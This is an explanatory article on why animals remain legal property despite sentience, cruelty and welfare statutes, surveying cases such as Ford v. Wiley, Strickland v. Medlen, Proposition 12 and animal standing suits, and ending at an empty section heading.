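# Animals as legal property despite sentience and welfare statutes

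## What does it mean in law for an animal to be property?

In most legal systems animals are property. A person or a company can own a cow, a cat or a laboratory mouse much as they can own a car, and the owner can sell the animal, use it and usually kill it. The same legal systems punish cruelty to animals, and some have statutes that declare animals sentient. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Scientists broadly accept that mammals and birds are sentient. Most who study the question think fish are too, though a minority still dispute that fish feel pain. Acceptance is more recent for octopuses and crabs, and the evidence is stronger for octopuses than for crabs.

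An animal can be both sentient and property, because sentience is a fact about the animal and property is a legal classification. An owner's affection doesn't change that classification either. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that pets are property in all 50 US states, including the minority where divorce courts give them more consideration than other property.

### Legal persons and legal things

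Western lawyers have long divided the world into persons and things. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both, and a legal thing is one that it treats as an object of others' rights. In *Blackstone on Property (1753)*, the English jurist William Blackstone puts his rules on animals in his second book, which covers rights over things, and not in the earlier book on the rights and duties of persons.

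In law, "person" is a technical term and doesn't mean "human being". A company has no body and feels nothing, but it can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue a supplier and owe tax, because lawmakers found it useful to make companies legal persons. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood*, treats human beings ("natural persons") and corporations ("artificial persons") as the two classical categories, and lists animals among the emerging ones. Slave-owning societies classed enslaved people as property, so being human has been neither necessary nor sufficient for legal personhood.

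In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, Kurki distinguishes three meanings of "thing": whatever is not a person, rights and duties, and property. Kurki finds the first two of little interest, but the difference between the first and the third matters for animals. A fox in the woods is not a legal person, but nobody owns it, so it is a thing in the first sense and not the third.

### A duty about an animal and a right of the animal

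A statute that forbids people to beat dogs gives every dog owner a duty concerning the dog, but it doesn't follow that the dog holds a right. Planning law may forbid the owner of a historic house to knock it down, yet the house has no right to stand, because the owner owes that duty to the public. One can read a cruelty statute (a law that punishes causing an animal suffering judged unnecessary or unjustified) in the same way. On this reading, the owner owes the duty to the state, which prosecutes, and the dog is only what the duty is about.

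Whether that reading is correct depends on what a right is. On the interest theory, someone holds a right when another's duty protects an interest of theirs. A house has no interests and a dog has several, so on this theory the dog plausibly does hold a right against beating. On the rival will theory, the right-holder is whoever controls the duty, by enforcing it or waiving it. A dog can do neither. (Nor can a baby, which is the usual objection to the will theory.)

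Kurki (2017), in *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, uses the interest theory to separate rights from personhood. Under that theory, foetuses hold various rights, such as rights against certain forms of abortion. Yet most jurists agree that a newborn child is a natural person and a foetus is not. If both points are right, holding a right is not enough to make something a person, and an animal could hold a right while remaining a legal thing.

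This goes against what Folková (2024), in *Beyond Dualism(s)*, calls the Orthodox View, that legal personhood is the capacity for rights and duties. Kurki replaces that view with a "bundle theory", in which personhood is a cluster of passive and active elements. The passive elements include holding claims against others and suffering legal wrongs, and the active ones include making contracts and being held responsible for one's own conduct. An adult normally has both kinds, while a newborn has only the passive kind. A dog under a cruelty statute has, at most, one or two of the passive elements. Prall (2025), writing about litigation in the United States, similarly holds that basic rights are one of several incidents of legal personhood, although recognising them may eventually lead to personhood.

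The dispute matters more once someone breaks the rule, since the dog owner must refrain from the same beating on either reading. If the animal holds the right, then arguably somebody should be able to go to court in its name. At present, animals ordinarily lack standing, the entitlement to bring a claim. In its 2022 decision on a captive elephant, New York's highest court affirmed a human duty to treat animals "with dignity and respect". In the same passage, which appears in the New York Supreme Court's *DeBlase v. Hill* (2025), it read the protective statutes as endorsing the legal distinction between humans and other animals.

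### What an owner may do

Ownership is a set of powers, and most of them apply to animals without much adjustment. A farmer who owns a sow may keep it, exclude others from it, and breed it, and will normally own the piglets. The farmer may also sell the sow at auction, borrow money against it, give it away, leave it to a relative in a will, or send it to slaughter. The owner of a healthy dog can usually have a vet put it down.

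The limits are numerous, and many have no parallel for other property. The Animal Legal Defense Fund, a US advocacy group, lists many of them in *How Animals Differ from Other Types of “Property” Under the Law*. Every US state has a felony cruelty law. Basic care laws require whoever is responsible for an animal, owner or not, to provide necessities such as food, water and shelter. California prohibits keeping a dog tied up for more than three hours in any 24, and Pennsylvania sets a limit of 30 minutes when the temperature is above 90 degrees Fahrenheit or below 32. Courts can ban people convicted of cruelty from keeping animals at all. Some laws ban particular uses, as Illinois and New York did in 2017 for elephants in entertainment.

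Legislators have changed how the law treats pets in wills and divorces while still classifying them as property. A cat can't inherit money because, as property, it can't own anything. But its owner can set up a trust, in which a trustee holds money and must spend it on the cat's care after the owner dies. Nearly every state enforces such trusts; New York has allowed them since 1996. In divorces, judges traditionally divided pets like any other property. Alaska, Illinois and California changed this between 2016 and 2018, and since 2021 New York judges have had to consider the animal's best interest when they decide which spouse gets it.

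The Animal Legal Defense Fund argues that rules like these make sense only for beings with feelings. This seems right about the care laws, since owners have no duty to keep an object such as a table comfortable. But under most of the rules, the owner keeps title to the animal. A Californian may not chain a dog for four hours, for example, but may still sell it. The group also points out that care laws typically exempt certain industries and practices. The legal scholar Gary Francione holds that ownership causes such gaps, but that is a separate question from what ownership permits.

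### Domestic and wild animals

The common law, the judge-made law that began in England and spread to the United States, has different rules for tame and wild animals. Blackstone wrote that a man may have "as absolute a property" in horses, cows, sheep, poultry and the like "as in any inanimate beings". The reason was that these animals stay in their owner's keeping and stray only by accident or because someone lures them away, and the owner keeps the title in either case.

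Blackstone wrote that wild animals (*ferae naturae*) are either not property at all or are subject to a "qualified" property that can be gained and lost. A trapper owns a captured deer while holding it, but generally loses ownership if the deer escapes and returns to the wild. In the United States, broadly speaking, the state holds free-living wildlife in trust, and a private person can acquire an animal only by capturing it, subject to hunting and conservation law.

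American law students still study the question of what counts as capture through a dispute over a fox. Lodowick Post was hunting the fox with hounds on waste ground when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed it and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805*, Post's lawyer argued on appeal that "hot pursuit" was enough for ownership, while Pierson's lawyer argued that ownership required physical possession.

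In *Pierson v Post*, the New York Supreme Court of Judicature ruled for Pierson. Both sides accepted that people acquire wild animals only by "occupancy", so Justice Tompkins turned to Roman and early modern writers to define it. Justinian's *Institutes* required an actual taking, and wounding the animal was not enough. Tompkins preferred a slightly looser test. A hunter who mortally wounds an animal and keeps up the pursuit has possession of it, because the hunter has shown a clear intention to take it, has deprived it of its "natural liberty" and has brought it under certain control. Catching an animal in a net or trap that makes escape impossible also counts as possession, but chasing alone does not. Tompkins's main policy reason was to keep the peace, since he expected constant lawsuits between hunters if seeing or starting an animal gave people a claim to it.

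Justice Livingston dissented and thought a panel of sportsmen should have decided the matter. He argued that the law should encourage people to kill foxes because they raid farmyards, and that people would not keep a pack of hounds if a stranger could step in at the end and take the fox. He would have given the fox to a pursuer who was within reach of it or had a reasonable prospect of catching it.

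The two judges disagreed about incentives for hunters. Neither gave any weight to the fox's interest in staying alive or free. Under the majority's test, a hunter becomes the owner of an animal by ending its freedom.

### What a dead dog is worth

The practical effect of property status is perhaps clearest when someone carelessly kills another person's dog. American courts generally limit damages to the animal's market value and award nothing for lost companionship, according to Harvard Law School's *Court refuses to allow emotional damages for negligent killing of a pet* (2016).

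The Supreme Court of Texas fully defended that rule in *Strickland v. Medlen* (2013). In 2009 the Medlen family's mixed-breed dog, Avery, got out of their yard, and Fort Worth animal control picked him up. Jeremy Medlen came for him but didn't have enough money for the fees, so the shelter hung a "hold for owner" tag on the cage. A shelter worker, Carla Strickland, put Avery on the euthanasia list by mistake. The Medlens sued for his sentimental value. They lost at trial, won on appeal, and then lost in the Supreme Court.

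In Texas, the owner gets the dog's market value or, if none can be established, its economic value, judged by its "usefulness and services". The court took this rule from an 1891 case about three poisoned Newfoundlands. Their owner could have sold them for $5 each, but they were well trained, and one barked differently for a man, a woman and a child. The 1891 court upheld an award of $25 a dog, $75 in all. The extra $20 a dog was for the work they did around the place and included nothing for the owner's affection.

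On the same measure, the owner of a show dog with a market value of $20,000 can recover up to $20,000. A frail 15-year-old pet has no market value and performs no services, so its owner recovers almost nothing beyond costs such as vet's bills. The dog's suffering and the years of life it lost don't affect the amount.

Texas courts award sentimental value for destroyed heirlooms, such as a wedding veil, which supported the Medlens' claim. If they had had Avery stuffed and someone had then carelessly destroyed the stuffed dog, they could have claimed its sentimental value. The court acknowledged that the law is inconsistent but declined to extend the heirloom rule to living pets. It noted that Texans can't recover for the loss of a brother or a best friend, and it saw no obvious way to allow claims for dogs but not for goldfish. It also accepted predictions by veterinary and kennel associations,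 among others, that larger awards would make pet care more expensive and so harm pets. That last argument is the weakest, since it came largely from groups whose members might have to pay. The court left any change to legislators and pointed to Tennessee, which since 2000 has allowed up to $5,000 in non-economic damages for a dog or cat.

In *DeBlase v. Hill*, a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, departed from the majority rule. In July 2023 Nan DeBlase was walking her son Trevor's dachshund, Duke, on a leash across a Brooklyn street when a driver went through a stop sign, killing the dog and narrowly missing her. The DeBlases claimed $1,500 for Duke and $479.84 in vet's bills, which is roughly all they could have recovered under the majority rule. They also claimed for emotional distress.

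New York lets a bystander recover for distress if she was herself in danger and saw an "immediate family" member killed or seriously hurt. In 2021 the state's highest court extended that phrase to grandchildren. Justice Maslow extended it to a dog, Duke, citing the pet trust and divorce statutes, changed social habits (about 75% of hotels in a 2016 survey called themselves pet friendly) and common sense. The exception applies only when a negligent driver kills a family pet on a leash held by the plaintiff, and the plaintiff was in danger and saw the death. Trevor, who owned Duke but was elsewhere, can recover the dog's value and the bills, but not damages for grief.

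Duke remained property throughout. The new claim belongs to Nan and is for Nan's distress, and the judge justified the leash requirement by calling the tethered pet an extension of the human's presence. The precedent is also fragile. Earlier appellate decisions had refused such damages, and Justice Maslow distinguished the two closest by finding that neither clearly involved a plaintiff holding the leash. Vet Candy's *New York judge declares dog an immediate family member* reported in July 2025 that the ruling was under appeal, and no appellate decision appears to have followed by early December 2026.

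## What do cruelty and welfare statutes forbid, and what do they allow?

English law punished people for harming animals long before it protected animals for their own sake. Under the Black Act of 1723, anyone who maliciously killed or maimed cattle could be hanged, but the law treated the owner as the victim, so a man who flogged his own horse to death generally committed no crime. The Puritans of Massachusetts were an early exception, with a code of 1641 that forbade cruelty to any animal kept for human use. In the nineteenth century, cruelty statutes made it an offence to mistreat certain animals, whoever owned them. Most welfare statutes, which set standards for how people keep, move, use or kill animals, came later. Both kinds of law still allow owners to do many things that hurt their animals.

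### From the owner's interest to the animal's

Lord Erskine's bill against animal cruelty failed in the British Parliament in 1809. Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and MP, succeeded in 1822 with *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle*, usually called Martin's Act. It applied to "any person or persons" who should "wantonly and cruelly beat, abuse, or ill-treat" a horse, mule, ass, cow, sheep or other cattle. The Act was new in making no exception for owners.

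Otherwise the Act was modest. It didn't cover dogs or cats. A magistrate could fine an offender between ten shillings and five pounds, and could jail one who didn't pay for up to three months. Fines went to the Crown. Somebody had to complain on oath, and the prosecution had to begin within ten days of the offence. If the magistrate thought the complaint frivolous, he could order the complainant to pay the accused up to 20 shillings.

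In 1835 Parliament replaced Martin's Act with a broader *Cruelty to Animals Act*, which covered dogs and other domestic animals and outlawed bull-baiting. Its preamble cites the "needless Increase of the Sufferings of dumb Animals", the "Demoralization of the People", and the danger to human life and property from badly driven cattle. Parliament thus added concern for the animal to the older concerns about public morals, safety and property.

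American states went through the same change, and New York's 1829 statute combined the old law and the new in one sentence. The first half protected owners by making it an offence to maliciously kill, maim or wound a horse, ox, sheep or other cattle "belonging to another". The second half made it an offence to maliciously and cruelly beat or torture such an animal, "whether belonging to himself or another". An owner could therefore kill his own ox but not torture it. New York extended its law to any living creature in 1867, after lobbying by Henry Bergh, who had founded the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals the year before. Many other states copied the new law.

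Cruelty statutes generally apply only once an animal has suffered. Britain's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* added a requirement that whoever is responsible for an animal take reasonable steps to meet its needs "to the extent required by good practice". These include a suitable environment and diet, the ability to behave normally, company or solitude as the species requires, and protection from pain, injury and disease. An owner who keeps a dog in a filthy shed can therefore break the law before the dog falls ill. The Act covers vertebrates other than those in the wild. The welfare duty extends only to animals that someone owns or is otherwise responsible for, according to explanatory notes by Defra, the government's environment and farming department.

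The duty has two large qualifications. First, a court must consider "any lawful purpose for which the animal is kept", so what meets a hen's need for normal behaviour presumably depends on whether she lives in a garden or a commercial shed. Second, the section doesn't apply to killing an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner", so the Act treats pain and deprivation as harms but not death by itself.

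### What makes suffering "unnecessary"

Both the early statutes and the modern ones prohibit causing an animal pain without sufficient reason, and judges had to work out what counted as a sufficient reason. The classic answer is in *Ford v. Wiley*, an 1889 decision of the Queen's Bench Division in England.

Wiley, a Norfolk farmer, had 32 two-year-old bullocks dehorned in October 1888. His men fixed each animal's head between two posts and cut off the horns close to the skull with an ordinary saw. One of the men said the bullocks could be heard a mile off and that he would never do it again. Some of the bullocks still had pus running down their faces more than three weeks later. Wiley expected each animal to sell for 30 to 40 shillings more. His side also argued that hornless cattle fatten faster, don't gore each other, and fit more closely into a yard or railway truck. The local magistrates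 acquitted him, and Ford, who had brought the prosecution, appealed.

Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins both held that the magistrates should have convicted. Together, their judgments set out four questions for a court to settle in order.

1. Did the animal suffer substantial pain? Nobody seriously disputed this. A veterinary professor testified that every stroke of the saw would cause excruciating pain, and that the suffering would last a fortnight or more.
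2. Was there a legitimate purpose? Coleridge accepted whatever an animal needs in order to reach "its full development or be fitted for its ordinary use". He refused to call it necessary to sell a beast for 40 shillings more, or to pack a few extra into a truck.
3. Could the owner have achieved the purpose less painfully? Cutting only the tips of the horns stops cattle from goring and hurts far less. A farmer who wanted hornless cattle could also buy a naturally hornless breed, at a slightly higher price.
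4. Was the pain in proportion to the purpose? Hawkins held that even when the purpose is legitimate, the pain can be so great that the owner ought to give the purpose up.

A farmer's sincerity alone did not excuse him. Hawkins would excuse someone who reasonably but wrongly believed in facts that would have justified the operation, but not someone who knew the facts and wrongly believed that the law allowed it.

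This is a real constraint, and Wiley lost despite an obvious commercial motive. But the judges measured his method against the purpose of producing beef, without considering whether anyone needed to raise bullocks for it. Hawkins described domestic animals as "designed for man's use", and Coleridge wrote of animals over which "we have been given or have assumed dominion". Both accepted castration, at least in many cases, because it makes male animals easier to keep and better to eat. Hawkins also accepted breaking a horse with some severity, since an unbroken horse is no use for riding or pulling. A court that takes the use as given can find that a farmer is hurting cattle more than beef production requires, but not that beef production isn't a good enough reason to hurt them.

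The test also depends partly on what other owners do. Coleridge's main evidence that dehorning was unnecessary was that English and Welsh farmers outside Norfolk had managed without it for 20 years. If they had all been dehorning, their practice would have been evidence that it was necessary. Custom was no defence in principle, and Hawkins expressly rejected a Scottish decision that had treated it as one, but it is hard to persuade a court that something is unnecessary when a whole industry does it.

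Other judges were more lenient towards farmers. In an 1885 Irish case, Mr Justice Murphy held that pain was not unnecessary if it let owners prepare an animal for slaughter faster or more cheaply. Hawkins quoted the case in order to disagree with it. Murphy's reasoning would make almost any profitable practice lawful. The disagreement continued after *Ford v. Wiley*. In May 1891, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a Norfolk MP told the Commons that five Irish judges had just held dehorning legal, as had three Scottish judges. He wanted the government to make the law uniform. In England today, regulations made in 2007 allow farmers to dehorn cattle, but ordinarily only with an anaesthetic.

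The necessity test survived several rewritings of the statute. In *Barnard v. Evans* (1925), the Divisional Court read "cruelly ill-treat" in an Act of 1911 as causing unnecessary suffering, and held that a prosecutor needn't prove that the defendant knew it was unnecessary. Section 4 of the *Animal Welfare Act 2006* turns the judges' reasoning into a list of considerations, including whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced the suffering, whether the conduct had a legitimate purpose, and whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose. A court also considers whether the person behaved as a reasonably competent and humane person would, and whether they complied with any relevant legislation, licence or official code of practice. Ministers issue the codes, which gives the government some influence over what counts as cruelty. This section doesn't cover humane killing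 either.

### Animals that the federal statutes leave out

Many statutes in the United States exclude some animals entirely, so a necessity test may never be applied to them. The best-known federal law is the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, which regulates laboratories, dealers and exhibitors. The current text on govinfo, the government's document service, defines "animal" as a dog, cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster, rabbit or other warm-blooded animal that the Secretary of Agriculture determines is used for research, for exhibition or as a pet. This leaves out fish, frogs and octopuses. The definition also excludes birds, rats and mice "bred for use in research", as well as farm animals used for food or fibre.

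These exclusions depend on what people want the animal for. A pig can be an "animal" under the Act if it is used in a study of heart surgery, but not if it is used in a trial of cheaper feed or fattened for bacon. A rat trapped in a barn and taken to a laboratory could also qualify, but a rat of the same species from a commercial breeder could not. Rats and mice make up the great majority of mammals in American laboratories, so excluding those from breeders leaves most laboratory mammals outside the Act. Congress wrote this exclusion into the statute in 2002 and, in the same law, asked for a report on what it would cost to include these animals.

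A separate statute, the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958, governs slaughter and approves two methods. In the first, a slaughterhouse must make "cattle, calves, horses, mules, sheep, swine, and other livestock" insensible to pain, for example by a single gunshot or an electric shock, before shackling and cutting them. The second is religious slaughter, such as the Jewish method, in which the slaughterer cuts the arteries of the neck with a sharp blade. The list of animals doesn't name chickens, turkeys or ducks, and the Department of Agriculture doesn't count them as "other livestock".

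The department says that poultry are protected elsewhere. The National Agricultural Library's *Humane Methods of Slaughter Act* cites the Poultry Products Inspection Act, whose rules require plants to handle live birds by "good commercial practices" and to ensure that they don't die of anything other than slaughter. This is a weak substitute, because the Poultry Act is mainly about whether meat is fit to eat, it doesn't require anyone to stun a bird before cutting its throat, and its rules judge handling by what the industry considers good practice.

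The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act omits poultry, which make up about 98% of the land animals slaughtered in the United States. The Act therefore covers about 2% of them, and the Animal Welfare Act covers practically none. Modern Farmer's *Poultry Aren’t Listed Under the Humane Slaughter Rule. Why?* (2017) put annual US slaughter at around nine billion chickens and about 28 million cattle, and the totals have stayed close to that since. Americans also slaughter roughly 200 million turkeys, 130 million pigs and two million sheep a year. No federal statute sets general standards for how farmers keep animals on the farm. Worldwide, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, in addition to fish, which official statistics record by weight.

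### Customary farming

Most state cruelty statutes apply to animals in general, so they could in principle protect farmed animals, but many states exempt customary farming practices. Pennsylvania, for instance, exempts "normal agricultural operations" from its main cruelty offences. It defines these operations by what farmers "adopt, use or engage in year after year".

An exemption like this reverses Hawkins's view of custom. In *Ford v. Wiley*, a farmer could not escape conviction by showing that his neighbours did the same, but in a state with a broad exemption, showing this is close to a complete defence. A practice therefore becomes legally safer as more farmers adopt it. Farmers' organisations reasonably argue that a farmer needs to know in advance what is legal and shouldn't have to depend on how a particular jury feels about castration. A legislature could provide the same certainty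 by listing permitted procedures and conditions, as England does, whereas a general exemption for custom lets the industry decide what is permitted.

Courts have sometimes rejected rules that treat all routine farming practices as humane. New Jersey's legislature told the state's agriculture department to write "humane" standards for livestock, and the department's rules allowed any routine husbandry practice taught at veterinary schools and agricultural colleges. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court struck down that blanket approval because a practice can be routine without being humane. It also struck down the rule allowing farmers to dock the tails of dairy cows, but upheld the rules permitting crates for pregnant sows.

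### The same operation on a dog, a pig and a mouse

People castrate several species with a blade and no pain relief, and there is no good reason to think this hurts a piglet less than a puppy. Texas law nevertheless treats the procedure differently depending on what the animal is used for.

The Texas Penal Code has one cruelty section for livestock (42.09) and another for other domesticated animals and captured wild ones (42.092). Both forbid torture, which they define to include any act that causes unjustifiable pain or suffering. Someone who did this to a pet dog at home would very probably commit torture under section 42.092, a third-degree felony that carries two to ten years in prison.

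American pig farmers routinely castrate male piglets without anaesthetic in their first weeks of life. Section 42.09 of the Texas Penal Code has an exception for any "generally accepted and otherwise lawful" animal husbandry practice involving livestock, so a Texas farmer who castrates piglets in the usual way commits no offence. Farmers do it because meat from uncastrated males can smell unpleasant and the males fight. But an anaesthetic would reduce the pain, and since 2011 US farmers have been able to use an injection that suppresses the smell without surgery. A court that followed *Ford v. Wiley* would have to consider whether those alternatives make the pain unnecessary, but the exception prevents Texas courts from reaching that question.

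A laboratory mouse, like the dog, falls under section 42.092, but a researcher who castrates one for a study of hormones has a defence if the work is "bona fide experimentation for scientific research". The federal Animal Welfare Act doesn't apply to mice bred for research. Laboratories funded by the National Institutes of Health must still follow a federal policy that covers all vertebrates, and a committee at the institution would have to approve a plan to withhold pain relief. Privately funded laboratories have no such federal obligation, though some accept equivalent rules voluntarily.

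### Fast-growing chickens in the Court of Appeal

At least one prohibition in English farming rules is stricter, on paper, than the necessity test. Paragraph 29 of a schedule to the Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 forbids keeping an animal for farming unless one can reasonably expect, from its genotype or phenotype (its genes or physical characteristics), that it can be kept without harm to its health or welfare. The Humane League UK, an animal charity, argued that the standard breeds of meat chicken fail this condition. Farmers have bred them to reach a slaughter weight of more than two kilograms in five to six weeks. The UK slaughters around one billion meat chickens a year, according to MRCVSonline's *Court rejects legal challenge against fast-growing chickens*.

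The charity sought judicial review, claiming that the Environment Secretary had misread paragraph 29 and so had an unlawful policy of permitting these breeds. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023. In *Humane League UK v Secretary of State* (2024), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously dismissed the appeal, though they agreed with much of what the charity had said about the law.

The court held that paragraph 29 is a prohibition with a proviso, and that it concerns harm from breeding. Applying it means comparing the animal with others of its species that haven't been bred in the same way. The paragraph doesn't apply if better housing would remove the harm. Minor or brief effects don't count, but the harm need not be obvious or especially serious. A farmer can't easily plead ignorance, because anyone keeping these chickens can reasonably be expected to know of the controversy and look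 into it.

The judges held that the ban in paragraph 29 applies to any breed that can be expected to suffer because of its genes, whatever its commercial advantages. One of them said the rules "unequivocally" put welfare before profit, according to The Independent's *Farming rules prioritise animal welfare over profit, Court of Appeal judge says*. The ban goes further than *Ford v. Wiley*, where a good enough purpose could justify some suffering.

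The ruling did not make any breed illegal, however. The charity cited trials suggesting that fast-growing birds have worse health, but the government disputed their validity, and the court could not decide who was right in a judicial review. By the end of the hearing the charity had accepted this and was asking only for declarations about what paragraph 29 means. The judges explained the meaning but declined to make the declarations. They also found the government's code of practice for meat chickens lawful, since the government had no duty to explain paragraph 29 in it. A ruling on the birds themselves would probably require a case about a particular breed on a particular farm, with experts on both sides, so the result depends on who is able and willing to bring one.

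### California's Proposition 12

In 2018, 63% of California voters approved Proposition 12, which sets minimum space for breeding pigs and some other farmed animals and, more importantly, bans the sale of products from animals kept below that standard. According to Justia's summary of *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the pork rule covers whole pork from breeding pigs, or from their immediate offspring, "confined in a cruel manner". Confinement is cruel if the pig can't lie down, stand up, fully extend its limbs or turn around freely. Each sow must also have at least 24 square feet, which SCOTUSblog, a news site on the US Supreme Court, compares to two bath towels.

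Under this wording, the test is whether a sow can turn around, whatever the farmer's reasons for confining her. A producer whose crates are too narrow can't sell the meat in California, even if such crates are customary, efficient or necessary for cheap pork. The law doesn't cover processed foods such as hot dogs and pizzas, and it doesn't regulate castration or slaughter. It also doesn't change the sow's status as her owner's property.

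Proposition 12 regulates sales, so it affects farms far outside California. According to pork industry figures in ABC 17 News' *Justices back Calif. law requiring more space for pigs*, Californians eat 13% of the pork consumed in the United States, and nearly all of what they eat comes from outside the state, particularly from the Midwest and North Carolina. Most American sows lived in conditions that would not meet the law's standard. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation therefore sued, arguing that one state was in effect regulating the whole country's pig farms.

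The producers based their challenge on the "dormant" commerce clause. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that trade too much. The producers objected to the cost to out-of-state firms, and did not allege that California was trying to favour its own farmers. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge by five votes to four on 11 May 2023, in an opinion by Justice Gorsuch (SCOTUSblog, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, 2023). The decision concerned the powers of states and gave pigs no protection beyond what California's voters had already approved, but it established that a large state can impose a welfare standard on producers elsewhere by controlling access to its shops.

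It also left Congress free to intervene, as the agricultural lawyer Tidgren pointed out at the time in *California's Proposition 12 Survives Supreme Court Challenge*. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to do so since. The latest attempt was the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have stopped states from applying such sales bans to pork from animals raised in other states. The House of Representatives passed it as part of its farm bill on 30 April 2026, but the Senate Agriculture Committee approved a version of the bill without it on 16 September.

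Farmers were divided over the override. Moynihan (2026), in *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market*, interviewed Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who opposed it because he gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California. Some Republicans also opposed it, partly to protect states' rights and partly because they saw it as a favour to Chinese-owned Smithfield Foods. On 6 December 2026 the leaders of the two agriculture committees released an agreed farm bill that leaves the override out (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*). Congress had until 11 December to pass it. Unless Congress puts the override back in, Proposition 12 stays in force whether or not the bill passes.

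## Who can enforce the law when an animal is mistreated?

Animals ordinarily lack standing to sue, so cruelty and welfare statutes depend on people to enforce them, usually police officers, prosecutors and government inspectors. In England and Wales, charities can also prosecute, and in the United States, people can sometimes sue over an injury they have suffered themselves. A statute does not protect an animal if nobody who can enforce it knows how the animal is treated, or if nobody chooses to act.

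### Why a protected animal can't sue

Judge Fletcher explained in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004) that a plaintiff in an American federal court needs both constitutional and statutory standing. Constitutional standing comes from Article III, which limits federal courts to real disputes. It requires a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a ruling is likely to remedy. A plaintiff has statutory standing if a statute gives that plaintiff a right to sue. Congress can't waive the constitutional requirement, but it can give statutory standing to anyone who meets it.

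A beaten dog has a concrete injury, but no statute lets it sue. Legislators often impose a duty to protect one group and leave enforcement to another. Criminal law works this way for humans too, since the state prosecutes a mugger and the victim doesn't control the case. But the victim can also sue the mugger for damages. If a dog's owner beats it, probably nobody has a civil claim.

### Who can act

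In the United States, state and local prosecutors handle most cruelty cases and decide which ones to bring. The Department of Agriculture inspects facilities under the Animal Welfare Act.

Responsibility for enforcement is more scattered in Britain, according to the Animal Sentience Committee (2025), a statutory body that reviews government policy. Home Office inspectors oversee laboratories, funded by about £5 million a year in licence fees. Official vets work in slaughterhouses. Local authorities inspect zoos, kennels and riding schools, and share responsibility for farms with the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA). Police and local authorities deal with pets, but nobody routinely inspects pet owners.

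No state body has a general duty to enforce the Animal Welfare Act 2006, but anyone in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution. The RSPCA, an animal charity, has long used this power. *Improving Animal Welfare Enforcement*, a report from a group of UK parliamentarians, credits it with around 85% of prosecutions over companion animals each year. The committee had no complaint about how the RSPCA handles reports of cruelty, but pointed out that the service depends on donations. The charity has been considering whether to hand its prosecutions to the Crown Prosecution Service, and it no longer takes part in farm enforcement.

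Some American wildlife laws let private individuals sue violators. The Endangered Species Act allows suits by "any person", even against the government. The person suing must still show an injury of their own, but courts accept fairly modest ones, such as losing the chance to watch whales. This doesn't help much with a horse starving in a private field, because a stranger who hears about it has lost nothing that a court would recognise. The Animal Welfare Act has no provision for private suits.

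### Three suits in animals' names

The plaintiff in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* was all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins, which their self-appointed lawyer named the Cetacean Community. The suit concerned a US Navy sonar that detects quiet submarines by emitting loud pulses. The pulses can travel hundreds of miles, and noise that loud can injure whales and mask their calls. The lawyer asked the court to ban the sonar's use in wartime and under heightened threat until the government had reviewed its effects.

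Fletcher held that Article III did not prevent Congress from letting animals sue through human representatives, as companies, ships and infants do. But Congress had not done so in any of the four statutes that the lawyer relied on. The Endangered Species Act, for example, defines the "person" who may sue by listing individuals, companies and public bodies, and it defines endangered species separately. An earlier opinion of the same court had called a Hawaiian bird, the palila, a plaintiff "in its own right". Fletcher treated that as a rhetorical flourish because conservation groups with undisputed standing had sued alongside the bird.

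Human plaintiffs had more success challenging the same sonar. In 2003 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, won a permanent injunction restricting the Navy's peacetime use of it in waters particularly rich in marine life.

*Naruto v. Slater* (2018) was about photographs that Naruto, a crested macaque, allegedly took of himself in 2011 with a camera the photographer David Slater had left unattended. Naruto lived in a reserve on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. After Slater published the photographs, People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) sued him for infringing the monkey's copyright. PETA acted as Naruto's "next friend", a person who sues for someone unable to do so.

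The whale decision bound the court to accept that Naruto had constitutional standing, but the court dismissed the case because the Copyright Act doesn't expressly authorise animals to sue and its rules on widows and children imply that authors are human. In the opinion, hosted by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the majority also doubted that PETA could act as Naruto's next friend, because PETA claimed no closer relationship with him than with any other animal and Congress has authorised next friends only for humans. Judge N. R. Smith, concurring, thought that without a valid next friend the court had no jurisdiction to consider the copyright question.

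*Justice v. Vercher* is a better test of whether animals should be able to sue, because the injuries were severe and the owner had admitted a crime. In March 2017 a neighbour in Oregon persuaded Gwendolyn Vercher to have a vet look at her horse. The horse was 300 pounds underweight, with lice, a skin infection and frostbite damage that will probably require a partial amputation. Vercher gave him up to a rescue group and pleaded guilty to animal neglect. She received three years' probation and had to pay $4,000 in restitution, according to the Oregon Family Farm Association's *Oregon Court* (2022).

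The restitution covered the horse's care only up to July 2017, but his injuries will make him expensive to look after for life. Kim Mosiman, who ran the rescue group, therefore sued in the name of the horse, by then called Justice, for the cost of his later care and for his pain and suffering. Justice's lawyers wanted at least $100,000, according to The Chronicle's *Can a horse sue for damages*.

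The Oregon Court of Appeals unanimously upheld the dismissal of the case in 2022 because the horse lacked the legal capacity to be a party to a lawsuit. Under Oregon's common law, only human beings and entities created by law, such as companies, have that capacity. Mosiman argued that Oregon's duty of minimum care gives a horse a right to that care, and that whoever holds a legally protected right is a person. The judges rejected both steps in their opinion, which is on the Animal Legal & Historical Center's site. They held that the duty limits what owners may do with a special kind of property but gives the horse no rights. The state's Supreme Court declined to review the case.

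All three courts left the matter to legislators. The Oregon judges suggested that a statute could let a person sue on an animal's behalf for specified damages in specified circumstances.

### Inspections and prosecutions on British farms

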